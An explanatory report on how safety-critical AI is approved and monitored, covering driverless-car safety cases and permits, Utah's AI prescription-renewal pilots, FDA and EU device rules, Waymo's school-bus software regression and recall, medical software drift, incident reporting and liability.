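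To test detection, the company runs 600 crossings on a test track with a dummy. The car detects the dummy from at least 30 metres away every time. By the rule of three, it probably misses fewer than 0.5% of pedestrians in crossings like these. It could still miss nearly one in 200, so the company needs much more evidence from supervised driving.

The strongest reason to doubt the test result is that the dummy was always in plain view. If a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, however good its detector is. The company could limit its claim to pedestrians who are visible from 21 metres, but then the safety case wouldn't cover the child. Or it could make the car slow to 16 mph beside parked vans so that it can stop within 10 metres, but it would then need evidence that the car recognises those places.

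UL 4600 lists hazards to consider but sets no maximum crash rate, so a safety case can look thorough and still support a bad decision. The people writing the safety case may also want to reach a particular answer. After a British military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment partly to guard against such bias.

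### Standards for cars and health software

Two other standards cover different causes of harm in cars. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which a fault such as a short circuit or a software bug makes a component behave differently from its specification. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its hazards tend to get stricter ratings.

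ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. It applies when low sun blinds a working camera, whereas ISO 26262 applies when a chip in the camera fails. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise dragging crash, which shows why cars need both standards.

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides responsibility for the safety of health software between the manufacturer and the organisation that uses it. Under the NHS's DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, with a registered clinician overseeing the work. DCB0160 requires the organisation to do the same for its own setting.

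Suppose a home glucose monitor loses its connection and the clinic's screen keeps showing an old, normal reading. The manufacturer can claim that staff will notice, because the screen turns grey after 30 minutes without data. Its evidence might be a trial in which 20 nurses all noticed the change. The biggest weakness of this evidence is that those nurses were watching the screen, while a real clinic may have nobody watching at 3 a.m. Only the clinic can fix this, by arranging night cover or sending the alert to someone's phone.

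### Releasing in stages

Releasing a system in stages limits how many people an undiscovered error can harm. A developer can begin with silent running, in which the software makes decisions that nobody acts on and engineers compare them with what a person did. For example, a triage program might rate every patient in a clinic for a month while nurses work as usual without seeing its ratings. Silent running is safe, but it can't show how patients would respond to the program's advice or how other drivers would react to a self-driving car's braking.

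The next stage is supervised use, where a person can overrule the software. The developer then removes the supervisor under narrow conditions, such as a few streets in daylight, and expands from there. At each step, the developer should state in advance which results would allow expansion and which would require scaling back. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to lower the standards after seeing the results.

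Waymo expanded in San Francisco in stages. It first tested with operators at the wheel, then gave driverless rides to employees in 2022 and opened the service to everyone in the city in 2024. It began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. California required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and carrying paying passengers.

The permits specified what a company could do but set no maximum crash rate. In August 2023, a state commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. The earlier stages had not shown how the car would behave after a rare kind of collision.

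### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary relief from state rules, with an agreement that sets out each company's safeguards. One of them, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software then checks Surescripts, a prescription data network, for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

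The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The drugs range from folic acid to blood thinners such as apixaban. A mistake with folic acid rarely matters much, but a patient who goes without apixaban may have a stroke, and one who takes it with the wrong painkiller may bleed. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

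The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

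The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic has to reach. The state later made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the state still has to approve the move.

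Reviewing 250 prescriptions can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that 250 renewals will contain none. The groups may also be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin and apixaban in the same class, so if the state uses those classes as its groups, a run of mostly aspirin renewals could lead to lighter review for apixaban.

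### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

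The 97% figure is generous, because the second review could only raise it. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, nobody looked at it again. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, and the database search didn't reveal it, the reviewer might not have known about it either.

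The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals (about 9% of all requests) overly cautious. Too much caution at this stage is much safer than too little, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed it. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. After such a change, the earlier agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use.

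The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but agreement doesn't directly measure safety, because two physicians can agree on a harmful decision. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which physicians disagreed with its AI, and found the risk minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

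### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a new clinical assessment, because the dose may need to change or the drug may have stopped working.

The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't address the board's concern about what would happen once physicians reviewed only a sample.

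The software's limited access to medical records is another concern, because a doctor might have told a patient to stop taking a drug without that appearing in the prescription database. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how the state weighed requiring access to patients' health records against the existing safeguards and the harm from missed medication. The state's slides for the board list better record access among the pilot's improvements.

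### A numerical pass mark

Utah set clearer conditions for a newer pilot, in which Nolla Health began using AI in October 2026 to prescribe acne creams and gels to patients with no existing prescription for them. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe the pilot's terms.

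| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI can prescribe | Renewals of about 190 drugs | New prescriptions and renewals of eight acne medicines |
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
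| Score needed for lighter review | None in the original agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should always send the case to a physician. The requirement to miss none is a weak test when few patients have such a condition. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the software catches all ten, it could still plausibly miss one in four such cases in the long run.

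Whether a system meets the 95% threshold can depend on how its performance is measured. Doctronic isn't subject to the threshold, but it would fail on the first physician's verdict (91%) and pass if either physician's approval counted (97%). An agreement should therefore define the measure as well as the score.

### Who approves a driverless car

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal official has to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to meet the standards. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads.

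On 3 September 2026, Tesla launched a commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining what data Tesla relied on when it certified the cars, and how far the certification depended on a judgement that some standards don't apply to them.

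NHTSA is working on eight changes to its rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla and the government both want to remove barriers to driverless cars but may disagree about how fast. A carmaker can apply for an exemption from the standards, but exemptions normally cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. That would be a tight limit for the national rollout that Musk has announced, according to Fortune (2026).

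Even if the audit finds that the Cybercab meets every federal standard, this won't show that it drives safely. The standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, and none tests whether software can do the whole task of driving. Regulators therefore depend heavily on data from cars already on the road. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data collection.

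In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. A 2022 EU regulation set out how to approve fully automated vehicles, initially only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Member states still control where the vehicles may operate. The UN rules from June 2026 go further than US certification by requiring a safety case and an audit of how the company manages safety. They come in two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles in advance and one for those that rely on self-certification. Governments still have to put them into effect.

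### Who approves medical software

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Whether software counts depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A program that diagnoses eye disease from photographs needs the FDA's authorisation before clinics can use it. Many devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but LumineticsCore, one such eye program, went through a separate route for new kinds of device.

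US law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and professionals must be able to review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the advice itself. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives only one recommendation, saying it didn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions. However, the studies of automation bias show that clinicians who can check a recommendation don't always do so.

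The FDA's other guidance that month gave makers of wellness products more freedom. A wristband can estimate blood pressure without FDA review if it is low-risk and its maker presents the readings only as information about general wellness. Apple's watch feature needed clearance because it warns of possible hypertension, which is a disease. Devices that take similar measurements can face very different rules depending on what their makers claim.

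Several kinds of health chatbot can fall outside device review:

- general chatbots whose makers don't intend them for diagnosis or treatment, even if people use them for both
- chatbots that give only general wellness advice, for example about sleep or exercise
- chatbots for clinicians that meet the conditions for exempt decision support.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device, since the FDA can also consider how the company promotes it. The exemption for clinicians' software doesn't cover advice to patients, so a chatbot that its maker sells to patients for diagnosing chest pain could be a medical device.

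Doctronic's status is less clear. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah can't waive federal law, as Holland & Knight point out, so the FDA could still classify the software as a medical device. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the state official in charge says his office will "take care of our side" and leave the FDA to decide its own position.

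The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Until then, makers of medical devices still need approval under the EU's existing device rules. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle law.

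### Lighter or stricter approval

The main argument for lighter approval is that people are already going without care. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. An executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

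Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if these figures are right, they don't show how many deaths an online renewal service would prevent. Some patients can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals wouldn't help them.

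Supporters also argue that regulators should compare software with ordinary care rather than ideal care. Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, a program that asks every patient about side effects might catch problems that a busy office would miss. But Oskowitz goes much too far in calling the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", because the pilot compared the AI's decisions with physicians' opinions and didn't measure whether its patients fared better than other patients.

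One argument for stricter approval is that a program that overlooks a drug interaction could do so for every patient who takes both drugs. Another concerns who bears the risk. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an accepted system without the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs, including injectable ones.

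One proposal is to license AI somewhat like a doctor. Utah's slides outline a version in which the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing authority would oversee it after that. This would suit a system that changes over time better than a single approval would. But regulators license doctors on the assumption that someone competent in one case will probably be competent in similar ones, and software can fail after small changes in wording that wouldn't trouble a doctor.

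The state's own principle is to demand more evidence when an error would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. That supports light conditions at first for acne creams, because the patient can see a rash and stop using the cream. It supports much stricter conditions for blood thinners, because the first sign of an error may be a stroke, and for driverless cars, because they can kill someone who never agreed to take part.

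Current rules don't follow this principle consistently. In Utah, physicians have to approve an acne cream before Nolla Health's first patients can get it. But a general chatbot can advise millions of people about chest pain without approval if its maker doesn't intend it as a medical device.

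## Finding and correcting errors after release

Testing and staged release miss some errors, so developers also have to find and repair them in systems that people already use. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an unusually well-documented example of this process, because cameras on the buses recorded the errors and Waymo had to explain the defect to NHTSA.

### An update that made cars worse

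Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, such as city buses and school buses. The feature caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

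Engineers call this a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that used to work. Moving out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the new predictions may have been better on average. The error came from combining the two, so testing each one separately could easily miss it.

To catch regressions, developers rerun a library of past situations on each new version before they release it. If every simulated school bus in the library pulled in its stop arm after ten seconds, a car programmed to treat itself as an obstruction after 30 seconds would pass every test. But a real bus may wait two minutes for a child in a wheelchair. Waymo didn't explain in its recall report why its tests missed the defect.

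### Detection and diagnosis

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Waymo detected this through its fleet monitoring, without a complaint or a police citation. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but Waymo doesn't say whether it was the same event.

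A single odd event rarely reveals its cause. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why the company's cars were passing school buses more often than before, and found the cause. Noticing such an increase requires knowing the earlier rate, so a company has to count these events even when nothing seems wrong.

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to settle on a fix, and only 18 more to test it and install it on every car. Remote updates shorten the time between choosing a fix and having it on every car, but they do little to shorten the time it takes to settle on one.

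Another Waymo committee decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed its report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road, because all already had the new software.

### Gradual rollout and rollback

Developers can also release an update in stages, starting with a few cars, which works well for finding frequent errors. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week across the fleet. If only 5% of the cars had run the August release for a month, there would have been a 71% chance of no citations. Monitoring might have caught other events, but a short trial on a small part of a fleet can't rule out an error this rare.

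Waymo's rollout fits this pattern. The release didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first event Waymo later traced to the defect happened about a week after that.

Another option is rollback, or reinstalling the previous version. It can stop a regression before anyone has found the cause. However, it also removes the update's improvements, perhaps including fixes for other dangerous errors. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention whether the company considered it.

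A company can also restrict where or when a system operates until a repair is ready. Waymo did this for flooded roads and, according to NHTSA's letter on the construction-zone recall, for freeways. It refused a similar restriction for school buses. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

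Complying with the request would have been expensive, because those hours cover both rush hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The company pointed to its low rate of injury crashes. That rate supports keeping the cars on the road in general, but it doesn't measure the danger to children getting on and off a bus. Keeping the cars off streets with bus stops during those hours might have been a reasonable compromise.

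### Violations that continued

Austin's school district could check Waymo's repair because all 519 of its school buses have cameras. A contractor's staff review the footage, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. The district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

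Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore seem to have had another cause, unless Waymo's list was incomplete. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, some of which may have come before the August release.

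The Austin district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the district's count of 19 ended on 14 November and some cars didn't get the fix until the 17th. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district reported a 20th by 1 December, and the total reached 24 by 12 January.

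Austin recorded fewer violations per week after the repair, but the numbers are too small to show that the repair helped. There were 19 violations in about 12.5 weeks before it was complete, or roughly 1.5 a week. If schools were open for five of the next eight weeks, the old rate would have produced between seven and eight violations. Austin recorded five, and at that rate chance alone would produce five or fewer about 23% of the time.

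Some of the later violations also looked different from those in the recall report, which describes cars that yielded to a bus and then moved off too early. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but didn't stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). A car that never stops may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and a fix for moving off too early wouldn't necessarily correct that error.

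In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo says it collected data on different patterns of flashing lights. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A few hours of testing in a parking lot can provide useful training examples, but can't show that a rare error has been fixed.

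### Comparing a fleet with individual drivers

Waymo received only 24 of the more than 7,000 violations Austin had issued for passing its school buses, but a district police official argued that people learn from a citation better than Waymo does. About 98% of those who received one in the first semester didn't receive a second, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

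This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. If 500 people each have a 5% chance of a violation in a semester, they will commit about 25 in total, and very few of them will commit two. A company whose cars drive the same amount, equally well, would also commit about 25, but they would all count against that one company.

The official still has a point, because a driver who receives a citation can correct only their own driving, whereas Waymo can change every car after the first citation. Repeated violations after a fleet-wide repair suggest that the repair was incomplete.

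A fairer measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of these encounters each week. If the cars had illegally passed one bus in every 5,000 encounters before the repair, then by the rule of three, 15,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. At 3,000 encounters a week, Waymo would reach that number in five weeks. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

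### The remote assistant who answered "No"

A better planner might not have prevented the violation on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

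The car had correctly decided to wait before it requested help. Its software could have avoided the violation by continuing to wait until its sensors no longer detected flashing lights, regardless of the assistant's answer. However, a false detection could then leave the car stuck behind an ordinary parked bus. A second assistant could check any answer that would allow a car to pass a possible school bus, since a delay of a few seconds does little harm there.

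The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause or said whether the assistant had a poor view, misunderstood the question or made a careless mistake. It is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### The investigation of the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

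Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the repair, but the cars did not necessarily get worse. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the repair and 60 in the 35 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost half. The real numbers are confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

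Most of Austin's publicly reported violations came before the repair, so NHTSA is probably also counting incidents from other cities, later months or Waymo's own records. NHTSA also defines incidents broadly, and its December information request included cars that passed a bus while its stop arm was only beginning to extend, which might not lead to a citation.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If its cars were still getting one a week in Austin, they would almost certainly have received at least one in about 20 school weeks. The lack of citations is therefore good evidence of improvement there, provided Waymo's claim is accurate and the district has kept enforcing the law in the same way. It is weaker evidence of improvement in cities whose buses have no cameras.

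Violations continued for months after the November repair, so it may have been inadequate. If the cars now behave well, that may be due more to later changes. NHTSA hasn't determined whether the later incidents came from the original defect, a different one or mistakes by remote assistants. Waymo reported no collisions from the original defect.

NHTSA could ask for another recall if it finds the repair inadequate. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo wants to keep discussing how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The procedure forced Waymo to publish a cause and a completion date, which NHTSA could check later incidents against, although "recall" is an awkward word when a company has updated every car before announcing it.

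### Performance drift in medical software

Medical software can become less accurate after release, even if nobody updates it, because patients, equipment or medical practice change. Developers call this performance drift, a form of distribution shift. For example, a clinic might buy a new retinal camera whose images have different colours, or start screening younger patients whose disease is milder.

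The University of Michigan's hospital used software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched the software off because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the software was producing false alerts (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

A drop in sensitivity is much harder to notice than a rise in false alarms, because doctors don't usually find out straight away which patients the software missed. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have an eye disease. If a new camera cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 60% while its specificity stays at 90%, the program misses 20 of the 50 instead of 5, but the number of false alarms doesn't change.

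| Results per 1,000 people | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Ill people missed | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 140 | 125 |

The program now misses four times as many ill people, but the share it flags has fallen only from 14% to 12.5%. Chance alone can easily cause a change that small. A clinic that monitored only the number of referrals might therefore see nothing wrong.

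It could instead ask a specialist to examine a random sample of the people the program had cleared. In a sample of 200, the specialist would find about one missed case before the change and between four and five after it. This costs money, but it doesn't rely on a patient coming back with damaged sight.

### Why developers rarely hear about missed diagnoses

A developer learns of a missed diagnosis only if a doctor later makes the correct one, finds out that software had cleared the patient, suspects that the software was wrong at the time, and reports it. Suppose doctors later diagnose 60 of 100 patients the software missed, know about the earlier screening in 30% of those cases, and report a fifth of the cases they know about. The developer would hear of about four of the 100.

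Telemedicine makes this worse, since the doctor who sees the patient later often works for a different organisation. The glucose-sensor fault was easier to find, because users could compare a reading with a finger-prick test on the same day.

An error report needs enough detail for engineers to reproduce the error. For a chatbot, this would include the exact messages and the model version. A hospital that knows only that "the AI missed a stroke" can't tell the developer whether the patient left out a symptom or the program ignored it. Logs can preserve this information, but someone has to link them to the patient's later diagnosis without violating the patient's privacy.

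Regularly comparing the software's results with later hospital records would uncover more misses than relying on voluntary reports. For example, a triage service could check how many of the people it told to stay home went to an emergency department within three days. Some of them would have gone because of a new problem, so a clinician would still have to review the cases.

### Changes approved in advance

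In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs another FDA review before release. This protects patients from bad updates, but the delay means that a developer that knows how to correct a dangerous error may have to leave the old version in use while it prepares a new application.

A 2022 law lets developers avoid some of these reviews with a predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA approves both together. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can then release an update that follows the plan without another application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same.

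A plan for a retinal program might allow retraining for new cameras. It could require a test on 2,000 new images, with a sensitivity of at least 87% and no drop of more than two percentage points in any age group. If the new version failed, the developer couldn't release it under the plan. Adding a second eye disease would fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

An overall score can still hide a regression. Suppose the old version finds 87 of 100 cases and the new one finds 90, but they have only 82 in common. The new version then finds eight people whom the old one missed, but misses five whom the old one found. If those five have a more dangerous form of the disease, the higher score is misleading. A good plan would therefore also test whether the new version still catches the most serious cases that the old one caught.

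Change control plans suit changes that a developer can foresee. They wouldn't have helped much with an error like Waymo's, which arose from an unexpected interaction, unless the required tests had covered that interaction. The plans also rely on the developer to run the tests honestly and to monitor the results after release. General chatbots that fall outside device review don't need a plan, so their makers can change the model behind millions of medical answers without asking the FDA.

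### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and another 44 involved delayed or lost functions.

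About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many faults were present from the start and that better testing might have caught them. However, many AI devices are new, and a device authorised in early 2024 could not yet have had a late recall. The share of recalls that come early may therefore turn out to be lower.

Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, a test of how well a device works on data from patients. Clearance based on similarity to an older device often doesn't require a new clinical study. The lack of reported validation supports stricter testing, but it doesn't prove that missing studies caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices studied but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. This may be partly because they sell more units or face more pressure from investors to release early.

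The low share of recalled devices isn't reassuring by itself. A device may have no recalls because it works well, because few clinics use it or because nobody has noticed its errors. A recall can also be a sign that monitoring works, as it partly was in Waymo's case.

### Reporting crashes and device failures

Regulators depend on companies to report incidents, but the US rules for automated cars and medical devices cover different events.

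| | Automated driving systems | Medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | NHTSA | FDA |
| What companies must report | Crashes in which the system was driving at the time or shortly before | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause one if repeated |
| Usual deadline | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed |
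| What the rules tend to miss | Dangerous driving without a crash | Harm that nobody connects with the device |

After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). But the order that requires crash reports doesn't cover cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone, so NHTSA had to request information about those incidents separately, under threat of fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

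The device rules are broader in one respect, because they cover malfunctions that haven't yet hurt anyone. They work less well when a device functions as designed but gives a wrong answer. A screening program with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 cases, and a clinic may treat each miss as an expected limitation rather than a malfunction.

Reports can also arrive too late to prevent further harm. In August 2025 NHTSA began to investigate why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit and 9% took more than six months. Another 15% or so had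 missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

Redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn from crashes. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash and the software version confidential. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) found in NHTSA's data that Tesla had reported 14 crashes in the first months of its Austin robotaxi service. At the time, Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so a reader could learn that a car had hit a fixed object but not why. Tesla might argue that details would help competitors, but they could also help those competitors avoid the same error.

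The most serious omission came from Cruise, whose reports on its 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that the car had dragged a woman. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. A regulator that didn't know about the dragging might have mainly blamed the human driver who hit the woman first, and missed the error in Cruise's fallback.

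Reports about AI in medicine often contain too little information to reveal patterns. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all concerned a handful of products. The other devices probably made more harmful errors than were reported. The standard report form was designed for physical devices and has no good way to record that a model works badly for one group of patients or has drifted.

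### Liability

The risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to repair known errors, because a jury may punish a company that knew of a danger and did nothing. The same risk can also discourage companies from recording errors, since an internal report may become evidence against them. Under the rules of evidence in US federal courts, however, victims generally can't use a later repair to prove that the earlier version was defective, so a company has less reason to delay an update.

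Hiding information can also be expensive. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The victims' lawyers had accused Tesla of withholding data recorded by the car. Tesla denied this and said it would appeal the verdict.

Liability works best when victims can trace an injury to its cause. Someone hit by a driverless car knows which company operated it, and the car has usually recorded the crash. A patient whose cancer was missed by a program may never learn that software was involved, and may find it hard to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. If the patient sues the doctor who signed off on the result, the developer might pay nothing and have less reason to look for similar misses.

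A new EU law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a developer liable for harm from a faulty update, or from failing to provide a safety update that was within its control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if a company refuses. Patients will still have to discover that a program may have harmed them before they can use these rights.
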